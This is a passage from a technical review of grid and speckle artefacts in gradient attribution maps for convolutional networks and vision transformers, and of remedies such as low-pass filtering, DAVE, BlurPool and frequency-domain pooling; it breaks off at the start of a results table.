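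Blurring also made the model's mistakes more like people's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.37 with a Gaussian blur of 2.5 pixels. Across a 224-pixel image, this blur halves the amplitude of a 17-cycle wave and removes more than 99.9% of a 56-cycle wave. The improvement does not show that the fine detail was noise, because a model can score higher on this benchmark by sharing human errors without becoming more accurate.

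### How a model can respond to a pattern without using it

Adding a wave tests only the model's sensitivity to it, but the effect of removing one also depends on its strength in the photograph. To first order, removing a set of frequencies changes the score by the sum of the model's sensitivity at each frequency times that frequency's strength in the photograph.

In natural images, the strength of a wave is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, according to Wolff and colleagues. A wave of 112 cycles is therefore typically 1/28 as strong as one of 4 cycles. If a model is equally sensitive to both, adding equally strong waves changes its score equally, but removing the 112-cycle wave from a photograph changes the score only about 1/28 as much as removing the 4-cycle wave. Such a model responds to alternating stripes, but they hardly affect its score on photographs, which contain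 so little of them.

The same reasoning applies to aliasing. A layer prone to aliasing can be harmless on a smooth photograph because, as *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) notes, nothing folds into the low frequencies if the input has no energy above the Nyquist limit after downsampling.

The coarser grids from ResNet50's last two downsampling steps start at 14 and 7 cycles, where photographs have plenty of energy. These steps also operate on feature maps, in which ReLUs can create sharp edges that the photograph did not have. A weak response to removing 112 cycles from the photograph is therefore poor evidence about aliasing deeper in the network.

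A model can also use a feature without being sensitive to it, once its output has levelled off. If more fur no longer raises the "cat" score, removing all of it may still change the answer. It is therefore worth both adding waves, which tests whether the model is sensitive to a frequency, and filtering the photograph, which tests whether the model uses it.

Papers on both sides of the dispute about noise blur this distinction. Muzellec and colleagues see the high frequencies as noise, even though the gradient establishes that the model is sensitive to them. Mehrpanah and colleagues infer that the model relies on these frequencies, but the gradient alone establishes only sensitivity.

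### The frequencies to which classifiers respond

Tsuzuku and Sato found that ImageNet networks are most sensitive to middle frequencies and fairly robust to high ones. They chose one wave for all photographs and all four networks, and compared it with random noise of the same maximum size. The table shows the share of predictions that changed.

| Network | Noise, 10 of 255 levels | Noise, 20 levels | Wave, 10 levels | Wave, 20 levels |
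|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 14.9% | 34.6% | 62.3% |
| ResNet50 | 8.5% | 16.1% | 38.7% | 68.5% |
| VGG16 | 11.5% | 19.7% | 49.7% | 76.3% |
| DenseNet | 9.5% | 16.7% | 36.8% | 63.5% |

The wave did more damage than noise of twice its size. Changing one pixel at a time had almost no effect. In most cases, networks without convolutions were much less sensitive to particular waves, which supports the explanation that convolution itself makes networks respond to them. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that max pooling protects some networks by mixing frequencies, but VGG16 has five max pooling layers and was the most affected of the four networks.

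Krishnamachari and colleagues measured gradients instead of changed predictions, and also found that ImageNet models are generally most sensitive at middle frequencies. The same architecture, ResNet50, was most sensitive to high frequencies when trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and to low frequencies when trained on photographs of house numbers. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small harmful changes to its input, moved the sensitivity to low frequencies on every dataset. So the layers do not determine the overall balance between high and low frequencies.

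When waves of a single frequency were added to the CIFAR-10 and house-number images to check the gradients, the networks made the most errors at the frequencies where their gradients were strong. This is good evidence that high frequencies in a gradient can reflect how a network responds to changes large enough to see.

None of these results establishes how strongly a network responds to its own stride grid. Krishnamachari and colleagues sum the power on each circle of the spectrum. This hides lattice points, as the Fourier signature does, and favours large circles, which contain more frequencies. A network whose gradient had equal energy at every frequency would therefore appear most sensitive near 112 cycles.

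There is separate evidence that classifiers use some fine detail. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found that both convolutional networks and transformers rely heavily on particular sets of frequencies to recognise some classes. These frequencies mostly correspond to textures, and relying on them helps on new test images that keep the texture but hurts on renditions such as drawings, which lose it. The literature review in *Beyond Compression* (2026) likewise describes standard classifiers as often relying on texture and being sensitive to high-frequency patterns that people barely notice. Removing all high frequencies from an attribution map could therefore hide detail that the model uses.

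### Aliasing and robustness

If a network responds to patterns that photographs rarely contain, an attacker can add them. Muzellec and colleagues asked in 2023 whether adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause a wrong answer, exploit the high frequencies in the gradient. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectrum of such changes closely matches the gradient's, whether the gradient is strongest at low, middle or high frequencies. This is expected, because common attacks follow the gradient. An attack will therefore use a grid in the gradient if there is one, but attacks don't need high frequencies.

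*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) claims more specifically that attacks work partly because of aliasing. It constructs changes to an image that people cannot see but that drastically alter the subsampled image. These changes strongly affect the network's feature maps, much as ordinary attacks do. The similarity makes the claim plausible, but two kinds of change can have similar effects through different mechanisms. A stronger test would remove the aliased part of an ordinary attack and check whether this weakens the attack more than removing an equally strong part elsewhere in the spectrum.

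*Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) relates aliasing in a strided convolution to the layer's numerical stability, and proposes suppressing the aliasing during training. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* proves that the effect of noise falls with the square of the downsampling factor if the layer smooths its input first. For example, averaging four independent noise values cuts the noise energy to a quarter, whereas keeping one of the four leaves it unchanged.

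These results support treating an architectural grid as a possible weakness of the model, even when the grid carries no information about the photograph. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the grid also matters for attribution scores. Deletion scores got worse after they removed it, perhaps because the original model actually depends more on some pixels.

### What one may conclude in each of the four cases

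Comparing phases and shifting the photograph show whether a pattern comes from the layers, and adding waves shows whether the output responds. Together, these tests distinguish the four cases described at the start.

- Layers yes, output yes. The map correctly shows a sensitivity of the model. It does not show that the photograph has anything special at the bright pixels. If removing the grid frequencies from the photograph leaves the score unchanged, the grid has no place in an explanation of this classification, but it still belongs in a study of the model's robustness.
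- Layers yes, output hardly. The gradient holds only for changes too small to matter, as with near-ties in max pooling. One may smooth the pattern away, provided one states the size of change at which the model stopped following the gradient. A smaller change could still produce the full response.
- Layers no, output yes. The fine detail follows the photograph and the model responds to it. A low-pass filter on the map would hide a real sensitivity. If removing the same detail from the photograph also lowers the score, and removing other detail of equal strength does not, there is good evidence that the model used it.
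- Layers no, output no. The attribution method has added the pattern, as gradient times input can. The pattern then says nothing about the model's sensitivity to fine changes, and the raw gradient is a better guide.

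## Patch grids in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. Attention layers then repeatedly replace each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens. ViT-B/16, a common version, uses patches of 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224-pixel image becomes 14×14 tokens. Cutting the image into patches downsamples it by a factor of 16 in a single step, even though the network has no pooling layers.

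### A convolution with a stride of 16

ViT-B/16 computes each of a token's 768 values as a weighted sum of all the values in the patch, with a separate set of learned weights for each of the 768. This is a convolution with a 16×16 filter and a stride of 16, as *LeViT* (2021) and *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) point out.

Because the filter is as wide as its stride, each pixel value meets exactly one weight per filter. Let g_c[p] be the incoming gradient for filter c at patch p, and w_c[r] the filter's weight at position r within the patch. The gradient at that position is

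∂f/∂x[p, r] = Σ_c g_c[p] · w_c[r]

Every patch uses the same weights, and only the incoming gradients differ. Suppose patches are two pixels wide and there are two filters, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Incoming gradients of 1 and 0.5 give the two pixels 1.5 and 0.5. A neighbouring patch with the same incoming gradients gets the same pair, so the pattern repeats in the map. A patch with incoming gradients of 1 and −0.5 gets 0.5 and 1.5, which breaks the repetition.

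The patch-embedding layer can produce a gradient pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, but it does not always do so. A 16×16 colour patch has 768 values, as many as there are filters, so the filters can combine into any pattern within a patch unless some of them are redundant. The grid looks more regular when the incoming gradients are similar from patch to patch. The gradient can also jump at every patch border, because no filter window covers pixels on both sides.

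*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* compared ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 and found a visible patch structure in the transformer's maps. The paper plausibly attributes this structure to the patch embedding, but it also claims that the patch size limits the map's resolution. The formula does not support that claim, since each position in a patch has its own weights. If a patch looks uniform, the cause must be the values of the weights and incoming gradients, or how the colour channels were combined.

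### Where the peaks fall

A pattern that repeats with the patches can have energy only at multiples of the number of patches per side.

| Patch width | Patches per side | Possible peaks in a 224-pixel map, in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 7 | 7, 14, 21, … 112 |
| 16 pixels | 14 | 14, 28, 42, … 112 |
| 14 pixels | 16 | 16, 32, 48, … 112 |
| 8 pixels | 28 | 28, 56, 84, 112 |

For 16-pixel patches, the two-dimensional spectrum has 255 such points besides frequency zero. The peaks at 14, 42, 70 and 98 cycles are the most informative because the 8-pixel blocks of a JPEG photograph can produce the other four peaks but not these. Comparing two transformers with different patch sizes is a stronger check because the peaks should move as predicted in the table.

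Some transformers, such as Swin, add a second grid by computing attention within local windows. *Does Explainability Transfer?* describes fine texture in Swin's gradient maps that lines up with these windows, but only from visual inspection. Swin's first windows are 28 pixels wide and its patches are 4 pixels wide, so one could distinguish their effects in a spectrum. The windows would produce peaks at multiples of 8 cycles per image, and the patches only at 56 and 112.

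### Why filtering helps transformers less

Muzellec and colleagues applied FORGrad, their low-pass filter for gradients, to a vision transformer as well as to convolutional networks. The table gives the faithfulness scores.

| Method | Transformer, before → after | Gain | Gain on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.16 → 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 |
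| Integrated gradients | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.11 → 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| VarGrad | 0.16 → 0.15 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Scores on the transformer are lower overall, which accounts for part of the difference. The best black-box method scores 0.20 on the transformer and 0.41 on ResNet50. Filtering closes about two thirds of the gap between SmoothGrad and the best black-box method on the transformer, and about three quarters on ResNet50. But for the plain gradient, it closes less than a tenth of the gap on the transformer and more than two fifths on ResNet50.

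Muzellec and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to smoother gradients and to the absence of max pooling or striding in transformers. Transformers do lack max pooling, but their patch embedding has a larger stride than any layer in ResNet50. The lack of max pooling cannot be the whole explanation, because ConvNeXt has none either and also starts with non-overlapping patches, of 4×4 pixels, yet filtering raised its plain gradient's score by 0.07. A remaining difference is that ConvNeXt reduces the resolution four times and the transformer only once, so grids from successive layers cannot compound in the transformer. Muzellec and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that something different may happen in transformers.

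### Why noise averaging leaves the spectrum alone

Applying SmoothGrad to a transformer hardly changes expected frequency, which Mehrpanah and colleagues use to measure the fine detail in a map. For ViT-B/16 the value falls from .222 to .221 in their scaled units, a much smaller drop than for ResNet50 or their plain ReLU network. In two transformers they trained on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with GELU, the value did not change to three decimal places, although the maps themselves may still have changed.

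The patch embedding may explain why high-frequency artefacts can remain after SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad averages the incoming gradients g_c[p] over noisy copies of the photograph, but the filters w_c are the same for every copy. The averaged gradient in each patch is therefore still a weighted sum of the 768 filters, and if those filters contain a lot of fine detail, so will the map.

This could also explain why noise averaging and low-pass filtering improved the transformer's faithfulness score by more than the sum of their separate gains. Averaging alone raised the score from 0.09 to 0.11 and filtering alone raised it to 0.10, but using both raised it to 0.17. Random differences between patches can produce slow variation across the image, which averaging reduces but the filter keeps. The filter does reduce the texture inside the patches, which averaging keeps. Nobody seems to have tested this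 explanation.

### Whether the output depends on the patch grid

Moving the grid by a few pixels changes which parts of the image share a patch. Ercan (2026) measured the effect on models that make a prediction for every pixel, in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*. Ercan ran the models on each image with the grid in four positions, shifted by zero or half a patch along each axis, then realigned the predictions and averaged them.

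On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, this raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 52.90% to 53.53%. Four ordinary whole-pixel shifts gave 53.22%. Sixteen grid positions gave 53.58% and took almost 17 times as long as a single pass. The gain was larger for matching points between two images, where accuracy with the DINOv2 network rose from 24.4% to 28.2%.

The gain from averaging predictions over four shifted grids suggests that the predictions depend on how the grid divides the image. But some of the gain may come from sampling the output more finely, since these models make one prediction per patch and interpolate between them.

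Ercan also tried averaging the four sets of tokens before the attention layers, and the score on one Cityscapes task fell from 51.94% with a single grid to 44.48%. The drop is unsurprising because the patch embedding is linear, so averaging the tokens amounts to feeding the network four overlaid copies of the photograph.

*Can't Find Waldo* (2026) placed the same content at different positions on a background and compared its representations inside Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. The representations grew more similar in the later layers of the image encoder, but clear differences remained. These differences may not come from the patch borders, because transformers also encode each patch's position.

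A cleaner test for a classifier would add a faint pattern of repeated 16×16 tiles to one copy of a photograph and the same pattern, shifted by 8 pixels, to another copy. The two patterns have the same strength at every frequency and differ only in their alignment with the patches. If the average response over many photographs differs clearly between them, the classifier is sensitive to the patch grid.

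### How DAVE removes the grid

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step attribution method for vision transformers, meant to separate patch-grid artefacts from the evidence in the image.

**Splitting the derivative.** Most layers of a transformer multiply their input by something that itself depends on the input. Attention, for example, multiplies the tokens by weights computed from those tokens. Such a layer has the form F(X) = L(X)·X + B, where B is a constant, and the product rule gives its derivative as

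L(X) + (change of L as X changes)·X

Wróbel and colleagues call the first term the effective transformation and the second the operator variation. They keep only the first, because the second can turn tiny changes in the input into large fluctuations. In practice, the software treats the attention weights and similar multipliers as constants during the backward pass.

Leaving out the operator variation can reverse the sign of the derivative. The activation function GELU, for example, multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x. At x = −1 the multiplier is 0.16 and the operator variation is −0.24, so the true derivative is −0.08, but DAVE uses 0.16. Similarly, if one part of the image matters only because it directs attention to another, the first term does not include that effect.

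This step does not affect the patch grid, because the patch embedding multiplies its input by fixed weights and so has zero operator variation. Wróbel and colleagues report that grid patterns remain in the effective transformation.

**Averaging over shifts and rotations.** DAVE moves the photograph slightly, computes the map, moves the map back and averages over many such moves:

W_eq(X) = average over τ of τ⁻¹[W(τX)]

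Here τ is a movement and W(τX) is the effective transformation for the moved photograph. Averaging preserves detail that follows the photograph, because it returns to the same place each time, but cancels patterns tied to the pixel grid, because they end up in a different place each time.

How well averaging works depends on the shifts used. Averaging over all 16 offsets in each direction would remove a fixed 16-pixel pattern completely, but takes 256 passes. Ercan's four half-patch offsets would remove the waves at 14, 42, 70 and 98 cycles but leave those at 28, 56, 84 and 112 at full strength. DAVE averages 50 random samples, with shifts of up to a tenth of the image's width and height and rotations of up to 20°. This typically leaves each wave of a fixed pattern at about 14% of its strength (1/√50).

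Wróbel and colleagues describe these movements as small, but a 20° rotation moves a pixel at the middle of an image's edge by 39 pixels, and half of the samples are also mirrored, which is not a small change. Rotating a map back usually requires interpolation, which blurs fine detail even if that detail follows the photograph.

The method also adds random noise to each sample and averages over the samples, as in SmoothGrad. This filters response frequency rather than spatial frequency, though Wróbel and colleagues call it low-pass filtering. For standard transformers, the strongest noise has a standard deviation of 0.87 and is added to the photograph at half strength, so the noise has about three times the photograph's energy if the pixel values are scaled to a variance of 1.

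Finally, DAVE multiplies the averaged result by the photograph. Some of the sharp outlines in its maps may therefore come from the photograph, as with gradient times input.

### Benchmarks and ablations

Wróbel and colleagues mainly used two tests of whether attribution falls in the right place. One is the four-photograph grid test described earlier, where an evenly spread map scores 25%. The other, the box test, measures the share of positive attribution that falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object.

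| Grid test | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Best earlier method | 58.4% | 55.5% | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 51.3% |

DAVE scored highest on all four networks. In the box test, it beat the best earlier method by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points on three of them and trailed it by 2.2 on ViT-B.

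B-cos transformers are designed so that their own weights serve as an explanation. With a standard patch embedding, this built-in explanation scored 79.7% on the grid test, and DAVE raised the score to 84.0%. In a version that starts with several ordinary convolutions instead, the built-in explanation scored 87.7% and DAVE scored 88.4%. DAVE reduced the difference between the two designs from 8.0 to 4.4 percentage points, which fits the idea that part of the difference comes from the patch grid.

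In a deletion test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, the class probability stayed highest with DAVE, but the results appear only as curves. Wróbel and colleagues also show that DAVE's maps stay consistent when the photograph is rotated by 5° and shifted by up to 20 pixels. This consistency is weak evidence, because DAVE averages over rotations and shifts like these.

The ablations do not establish which step produces the gains. On 6,000 photographs, rotations of up to 20° changed the models' probabilities relatively little, and the benchmark scores stopped improving after 50 samples. Wróbel and colleagues compare maps for the three steps only by eye. Their conference slides add pictures of a panda, a butterfly and an airliner with and without the operator variation, again without scores.

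The small difference between gradient times input and SmoothGrad suggests that noise of the usual strength contributes little. Spatial averaging could contribute a lot for reasons unrelated to the grid, since Rao, Böhle and Schiele found that blurring a map can raise its score on this kind of test. Applying the same shifts and rotations to the plain gradient would show how much the first step adds, and a blurred map would be a useful second control.

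### What averaging over shifts discards

In slides for a talk on DAVE, Schiele, Tabor and colleagues state their assumption that, for a well-trained model, global noise stays fixed in space while the true attribution moves with the image. The drawback is that DAVE discards any component that does not move with the image, even if the model is sensitive to it. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that grid patterns "contribute to the model's overall behavior" but consider them of little use for explaining a single prediction.

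The loss can be calculated exactly for the earlier linear model, whose weights alternate between 2/3 and 1/3. This model has no operator variation to remove, and noise does not change its gradient. Averaging over equal numbers of odd and even shifts has the same effect as the low-pass filter and hides the model's response to alternating stripes.

The same premise can hide sensitivities unrelated to patches. Suppose a classifier has learned that a hospital's stamp in the bottom left corner of an X-ray indicates a disease, but does not respond to it anywhere else. Many of DAVE's shifts, rotations and mirror images move the stamp out of that corner, so the averaged map will understate its importance, which someone checking the model for such shortcuts would want to see.

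Averaging the ordinary gradient over shifts that wrap around at the borders, without dropping the operator variation, gives the exact gradient of the model's average score over the shifted photographs. The resulting map correctly describes a model that examines the image at several grid positions, as Ercan's does. Its difference from the plain gradient map is the part that depends on using a single position.

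## Removing the pattern: filters, altered backward passes and anti-aliased networks

One can remove a grid or speckle by changing the finished map, the backward pass that produces it, or the model. These remedies address different causes.

| Remedy | What it changes | Grid from strides | Speckle from max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over input noise | Map | Stays | Weakens where the largest values are close |
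| Low-pass filter | Map | Disappears above the cut-off | Disappears above the cut-off |
| Averaging the gradient at each strided layer | Backward pass | Mostly disappears | Largely stays |
| Sharing the gradient within each pooling window | Backward pass | Stays | Mostly disappears |
| Blurring before subsampling | Model | Mostly disappears | Largely stays |

Smoothing the ReLUs also changes the model, but it acts on the speckle they cause and not on the grid.

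### Averaging and filtering the map

SmoothGrad can blur max-pooling speckle because the noise it adds to the photograph changes which value in a window is largest. If a window holds 0.50 and 0.51, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reaches both values, their order flips in 47% of the noisy copies, so the two pixels receive almost equal gradients on average. If the values are 0.2 and 0.8, the order almost never flips and averaging changes almost nothing. In the best case, where the position of the largest value in each 2×2 window is random in every copy, averaging 50 copies cuts the speckle's share of the energy from 75% to 6%.

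A strided convolution applies the same weights to every copy, so averaging does not remove its grid. With an average incoming gradient of 1, the filter (1, 1, 1)/3 at stride 2 gives even pixels an average gradient of 2/3 and odd pixels 1/3. Averaging can even make the grid easier to see. If each incoming gradient varies independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 2, the odd pixels in a single map have a standard deviation of about 0.67, twice the difference between odd and even pixels. Averaging over 50 independent copies reduces this to about 0.09, while the difference stays at 1/3.

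The amount of noise also affects what the map shows. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* recommends about 50 copies and a standard deviation between 5% and 20% of the pixel range. For the version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, Mehrpanah and colleagues show that gradient and noise together weight each response frequency ω by

ω² · e^(−8π²σ²ω²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The weight is greatest at ω = 0.11/σ. Raising the noise from 5% to 20% therefore moves the peak from 2.3 cycles over a pixel's brightness range to 0.6. They prove that the attributions at two noise levels can contradict each other, so it is safer to show maps for both than to pick the one that looks best.

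Another approach changes the images over which integrated gradients averages. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits the difference between the photograph and the baseline into components and adds the strongest first. In photographs, the strongest components are usually the large shapes, and the resulting maps are cleaner. But every gradient still passes through the same strided layers, so this method does not cancel the grid pattern those layers produce either.

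A low-pass filter such as FORGrad removes the grid along with any other detail above its cut-off. When the stride is known, a box filter as wide as the grid's period is a milder option. On a 224-pixel map, a 4×4 box removes the fixed grids at 56 and 112 cycles but keeps 93% of a 12-cycle wave and 37% of a 40-cycle one. The box must be applied to the signed map, before absolute values are taken. For ResNet50's coarsest grid, it would have to be 32 pixels wide, which would leave little more detail than a Grad-CAM map.

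### Averaging four copies of the gradient

Herdt and colleagues avoid such a wide blur by smoothing the gradient inside the network. Each strided convolution except the first passes back the average of four copies of the gradient it would otherwise pass back: one unshifted, one shifted one position horizontally, one shifted one position vertically, and one shifted both ways. Values shifted off one edge of the map wrap around to the opposite edge.

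If p[m, n] is the original gradient, the result is

q[m, n] = ¼ · (p[m, n] + p[m−1, n] + p[m, n−1] + p[m−1, n−1])

This is a 2×2 box filter. For vertical and horizontal frequencies u and v in radians per position, its response has magnitude |cos(u/2)·cos(v/2)|. The response is zero whenever u or v equals π, the Nyquist frequency, so the filter removes alternating rows, alternating columns and checkerboards. In their blank-image example, every 2×2 window contains three +1s and one −1 wherever it starts, so the averaged gradient is ½ everywhere.

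The average also gives the layer's filter the stride-sized box that Kinoshita and Kiya require, so a constant gradient stays constant. Copies of a varying gradient become weaker but do not vanish. With the filter (1, 1, 1)/3, the 100-cycle copy of a 12-cycle wave falls from 31% of the wave's strength to 5%.

Smoothing at the layer where a grid begins removes coarse grids as easily as fine ones. The grid from ResNet50's last downsampling step repeats every 32 pixels in the image, but every two positions on the 14×14 map where it starts. Smoothing there also leaves the detail added by later steps of the backward pass sharper than a 32-pixel blur of the finished attribution map would.

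As a side effect, each average shifts the gradient by half a position, and the shifts add up because all the rolls go in the same direction. In ResNet50, the three altered steps shift it by a total of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 image pixels down and to the right by the time it reaches the 56×56 map. Rolling in opposite directions at alternate layers would reduce the shift, and a symmetric filter such as (1, 2, 1)/4 would avoid it.

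The smoothed gradient is also no longer the model's own and, like a low-pass filtered one, can hide a real response to alternating stripes.

### The same average in the forward pass, and trained replacements

Herdt and colleagues also built networks that have smoother gradients with an unmodified backward pass. In one version, each altered layer processes four rolled copies of its input and averages the outputs, which amounts to blurring the input with the same 2×2 box. The other version uses the replacement layers described earlier, which are trained to imitate the originals, with bilinear downsampling to half size instead of a stride. This downsampling usually averages each 2×2 block, so the backward pass spreads the gradient evenly across the block.

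| ImageNet accuracy | Original | Bilinear replacements | Forward averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.29% | 73.12% | 53.25% |
| ResNet50 | 76.15% | 76.05% | 73.00% |
| ResNet50, trained to resist attacks | 57.89% | 57.86% | 56.10% |

Forward averaging lowers ResNet34's accuracy by 20 percentage points because the weights were trained on unblurred inputs. Accuracy understates how much a model has changed. When Herdt and colleagues added up the absolute changes in all class probabilities for each image, ResNet34's total averaged 0.96 with forward averaging, where 2 is the maximum. With the bilinear replacements it averaged 0.10, so even this close imitation moved about 5% of the probability to other classes.

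The next table compares DeepLift maps from hidden layers with those of the original networks. Lower is better for total variation and deletion, and higher is better for insertion.

| Change | Total variation | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging in the backward pass | −13.9% | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Averaging in the forward pass | −17.2% | −7.02% | +44.2% |
| Bilinear replacements | −10.5% | +2.14% | +11.8% |

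(Their conclusion gives the last deletion figure as 11.4%.) The percentages make the loss in deletion look far larger than the gain in insertion because deletion scores are much smaller. ResNet34's best scores were 0.679 for insertion and 0.045 for deletion. At those levels, the bilinear replacements would raise insertion by 0.015 and deletion by 0.005, a small net gain. Averaging in the backward pass would leave the difference between the scores almost unchanged, while averaging in the forward pass would clearly reduce it.

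### Why deletion got worse

Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original model's strides make it rely on some pixels more than others, whereas the bilinear version relies on them more evenly. If so, the original's uneven map ranks the pixels correctly, and deleting the top-ranked ones quickly degrades the model's performance.

The version that averages only in the backward pass is the better test, because it leaves the model unchanged and a worse score can only come from the map. Its deletion score did get worse, as their explanation predicts. But any smoother map would score worse if deletion favours scattered pixels, as it did with the random maps of Muzellec and colleagues. The 14-pixel displacement could also have contributed.

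Another of their results partly supports the explanation. When they replaced all of ResNet34's weights with random ones, the maps still scored slightly better on deletion than random noise. They attribute this to the architecture. A random network has the same strides, so its map could favour some of the same positions. However, DeepLift also multiplies by the difference between the layer's activations and the baseline's, which can bring in outlines from the photograph.

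A modified map could distinguish between the two explanations. One first subtracts a smoothed map, corrected for the displacement, from the original, which leaves the grid and other fine detail. One then shifts this detail by one position and adds it back to the smoothed map. The new map is about as scattered as the original, but its bright points are in the wrong places. If its deletion score is as good as the original's, the advantage comes from scattering. If the score is worse, the model depended on the positions that the original map marked.

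The benefit is easier to see when reading a map by eye. In a network that marks tumours in tissue scans, checkerboards dominated the original hidden-layer maps, while the bilinear version's maps showed individual cell nuclei. Herdt and colleagues recommend starting with the backward average, which needs no training, and training replacements only if the hidden-layer maps prove useful.

### Sharing the gradient of max pooling

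Averaging at the strided convolutions does not change how max pooling selects a value from each window. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on visualising what a network detects, describes a remedy for GoogLeNet, whose strided max pooling produced noise and checkerboards. Its software divides each window's gradient in proportion to the activations, so activations of 1, 3, 4 and 0 get ⅛, ⅜, ½ and 0 of the gradient. This does not even out the number of windows that cover each position, so a separate step cancels the checkerboard.

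The article presents this as a way to keep noise from dominating its displays, not as a more accurate derivative. The 3 receives three eighths of the gradient, even though raising it slightly would not change the maximum. In DAVE, Wróbel and colleagues also alter the backward pass before averaging over noise.

### Blurring before subsampling

Anti-aliased networks remove high frequencies in the forward pass before a layer discards samples. Zhang does this with a layer called BlurPool, which blurs its input with a fixed filter and then subsamples it. Max pooling and strided convolution layers are changed to use a stride of 1, and each is followed by BlurPool.

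In Zhang's example, shifting the input by one pixel changes the max-pooling output from 0, 1, 0, 1 to 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur (1, 2, 1)/4, the outputs before and after the shift are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, so the largest difference falls from 1 to 0.25.

The backward pass inserts zeros and then applies the same blur. Zhang offers the filters (1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), each scaled to sum to 1. The first is a box and the other two are that box convolved with itself repeatedly, so none of them turns a constant gradient into a grid. Inserting zeros also gives a 12-cycle wave a copy at 100 cycles. After blurring, the copy has 17%, 3% and 0.1% of the wave's amplitude for the three filters respectively.

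BlurPool does much less to reduce max-pooling speckle, because the maximum still routes the smoothed gradient only to the largest value in each window. With 2×2 windows, random values and a constant incoming gradient, the result is the same as for max pooling with a stride of 1, apart from a scaling factor. Speckle then makes up 66% of the energy, compared with 75% for ordinary max pooling with a stride of 2. Smooth gradients also require replacing the maximum, for instance with an average.

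Zhang notes that simply inserting a blur into a deep network makes it perform worse, which fits the loss that Herdt and colleagues saw with forward averaging. With BlurPool, however, Zhang reports higher ImageNet accuracy across several architectures. For an already trained network, Zhang suggests on the accompanying software's page, *Antialiased CNNs*, copying the old weights into an anti-aliased version and fine-tuning it. This takes less computation than training from scratch, but it still produces a different model.

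Kinoshita and Kiya also added the blur before training. They put a fixed 2×2 box filter before each strided convolution in four networks and trained them on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy rose from 58.5% to as much as 67.1% for a small network, from 81.2% to 86.2% for ResNet-18 and from 85.2% to 86.3% for ResNet-101. They attribute the gains to the absence of checkerboards in the training gradients. The blur may also have made the networks less sensitive to small shifts, which would particularly help here because they trained without shifted or otherwise altered copies of the images.

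### Downsampling in the frequency domain

Short blur filters weaken high frequencies but don't remove them completely. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) instead takes the Fourier transform of each feature map, keeps only the lower half of the frequencies in each direction and transforms back. A 224-pixel map becomes a 112-pixel map, and frequencies above 56 cycles can't alias into it. The backward pass sets the discarded frequencies to zero, so a 12-cycle wave in the gradient produces no copy at 100 cycles.

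The sharp cut causes ringing. In the backward pass, a single bright gradient value spreads into a ripple whose first negative trough, three pixels away, is about a fifth as strong as its peak. The ASAP layer, introduced in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023), also reduces this second kind of artefact. It multiplies the remaining frequencies by a Hamming window, which falls smoothly from 1 at frequency zero to 0.08 at the cut-off. The window also weakens some of the detail that the smaller map could have kept.

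### Anti-aliased B-cos networks for chest X-rays

B-cos networks provide an unusual test because their explanation is part of how they compute the answer. A B-cos unit with input x and a weight vector ŵ of length 1 outputs

(ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. With B = 2, a unit responds strongly only if the input points in nearly the same direction as its weights. For a given image, the cosine is just a number, so the layer acts as a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives one weight per pixel value, and weight times value is that pixel's contribution. Without bias terms, the contributions add up to the class score.

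In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues trace the grids in these maps to aliasing in the forward pass, which distorts both the product ŵ · x and the cosine. Strided layers can also cause grids directly, because computing the pixel weights from a class score involves multiplying by the transpose of each layer's matrix, as in backpropagation, and this inserts zeros at each strided layer. The map can therefore show a grid even for a smooth X-ray that causes no aliasing.

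Arya and colleagues replaced the stride-2 convolutions with ordinary convolutions plus BlurPool or ASAP. They trained on two X-ray datasets with boxes marking the abnormal regions, RSNA (pneumonia) and VinBigData (14 kinds of finding). Each result is an average over 15 training runs. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds. Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the boxes, divided by the total area they cover. Pointing precision is the share of positive attribution inside the boxes. Each cell gives the percentages for standard B-cos, BlurPool and ASAP, in that order.

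| Dataset and network | Recall | Overlap | Pointing precision |
|---|---|---|---|
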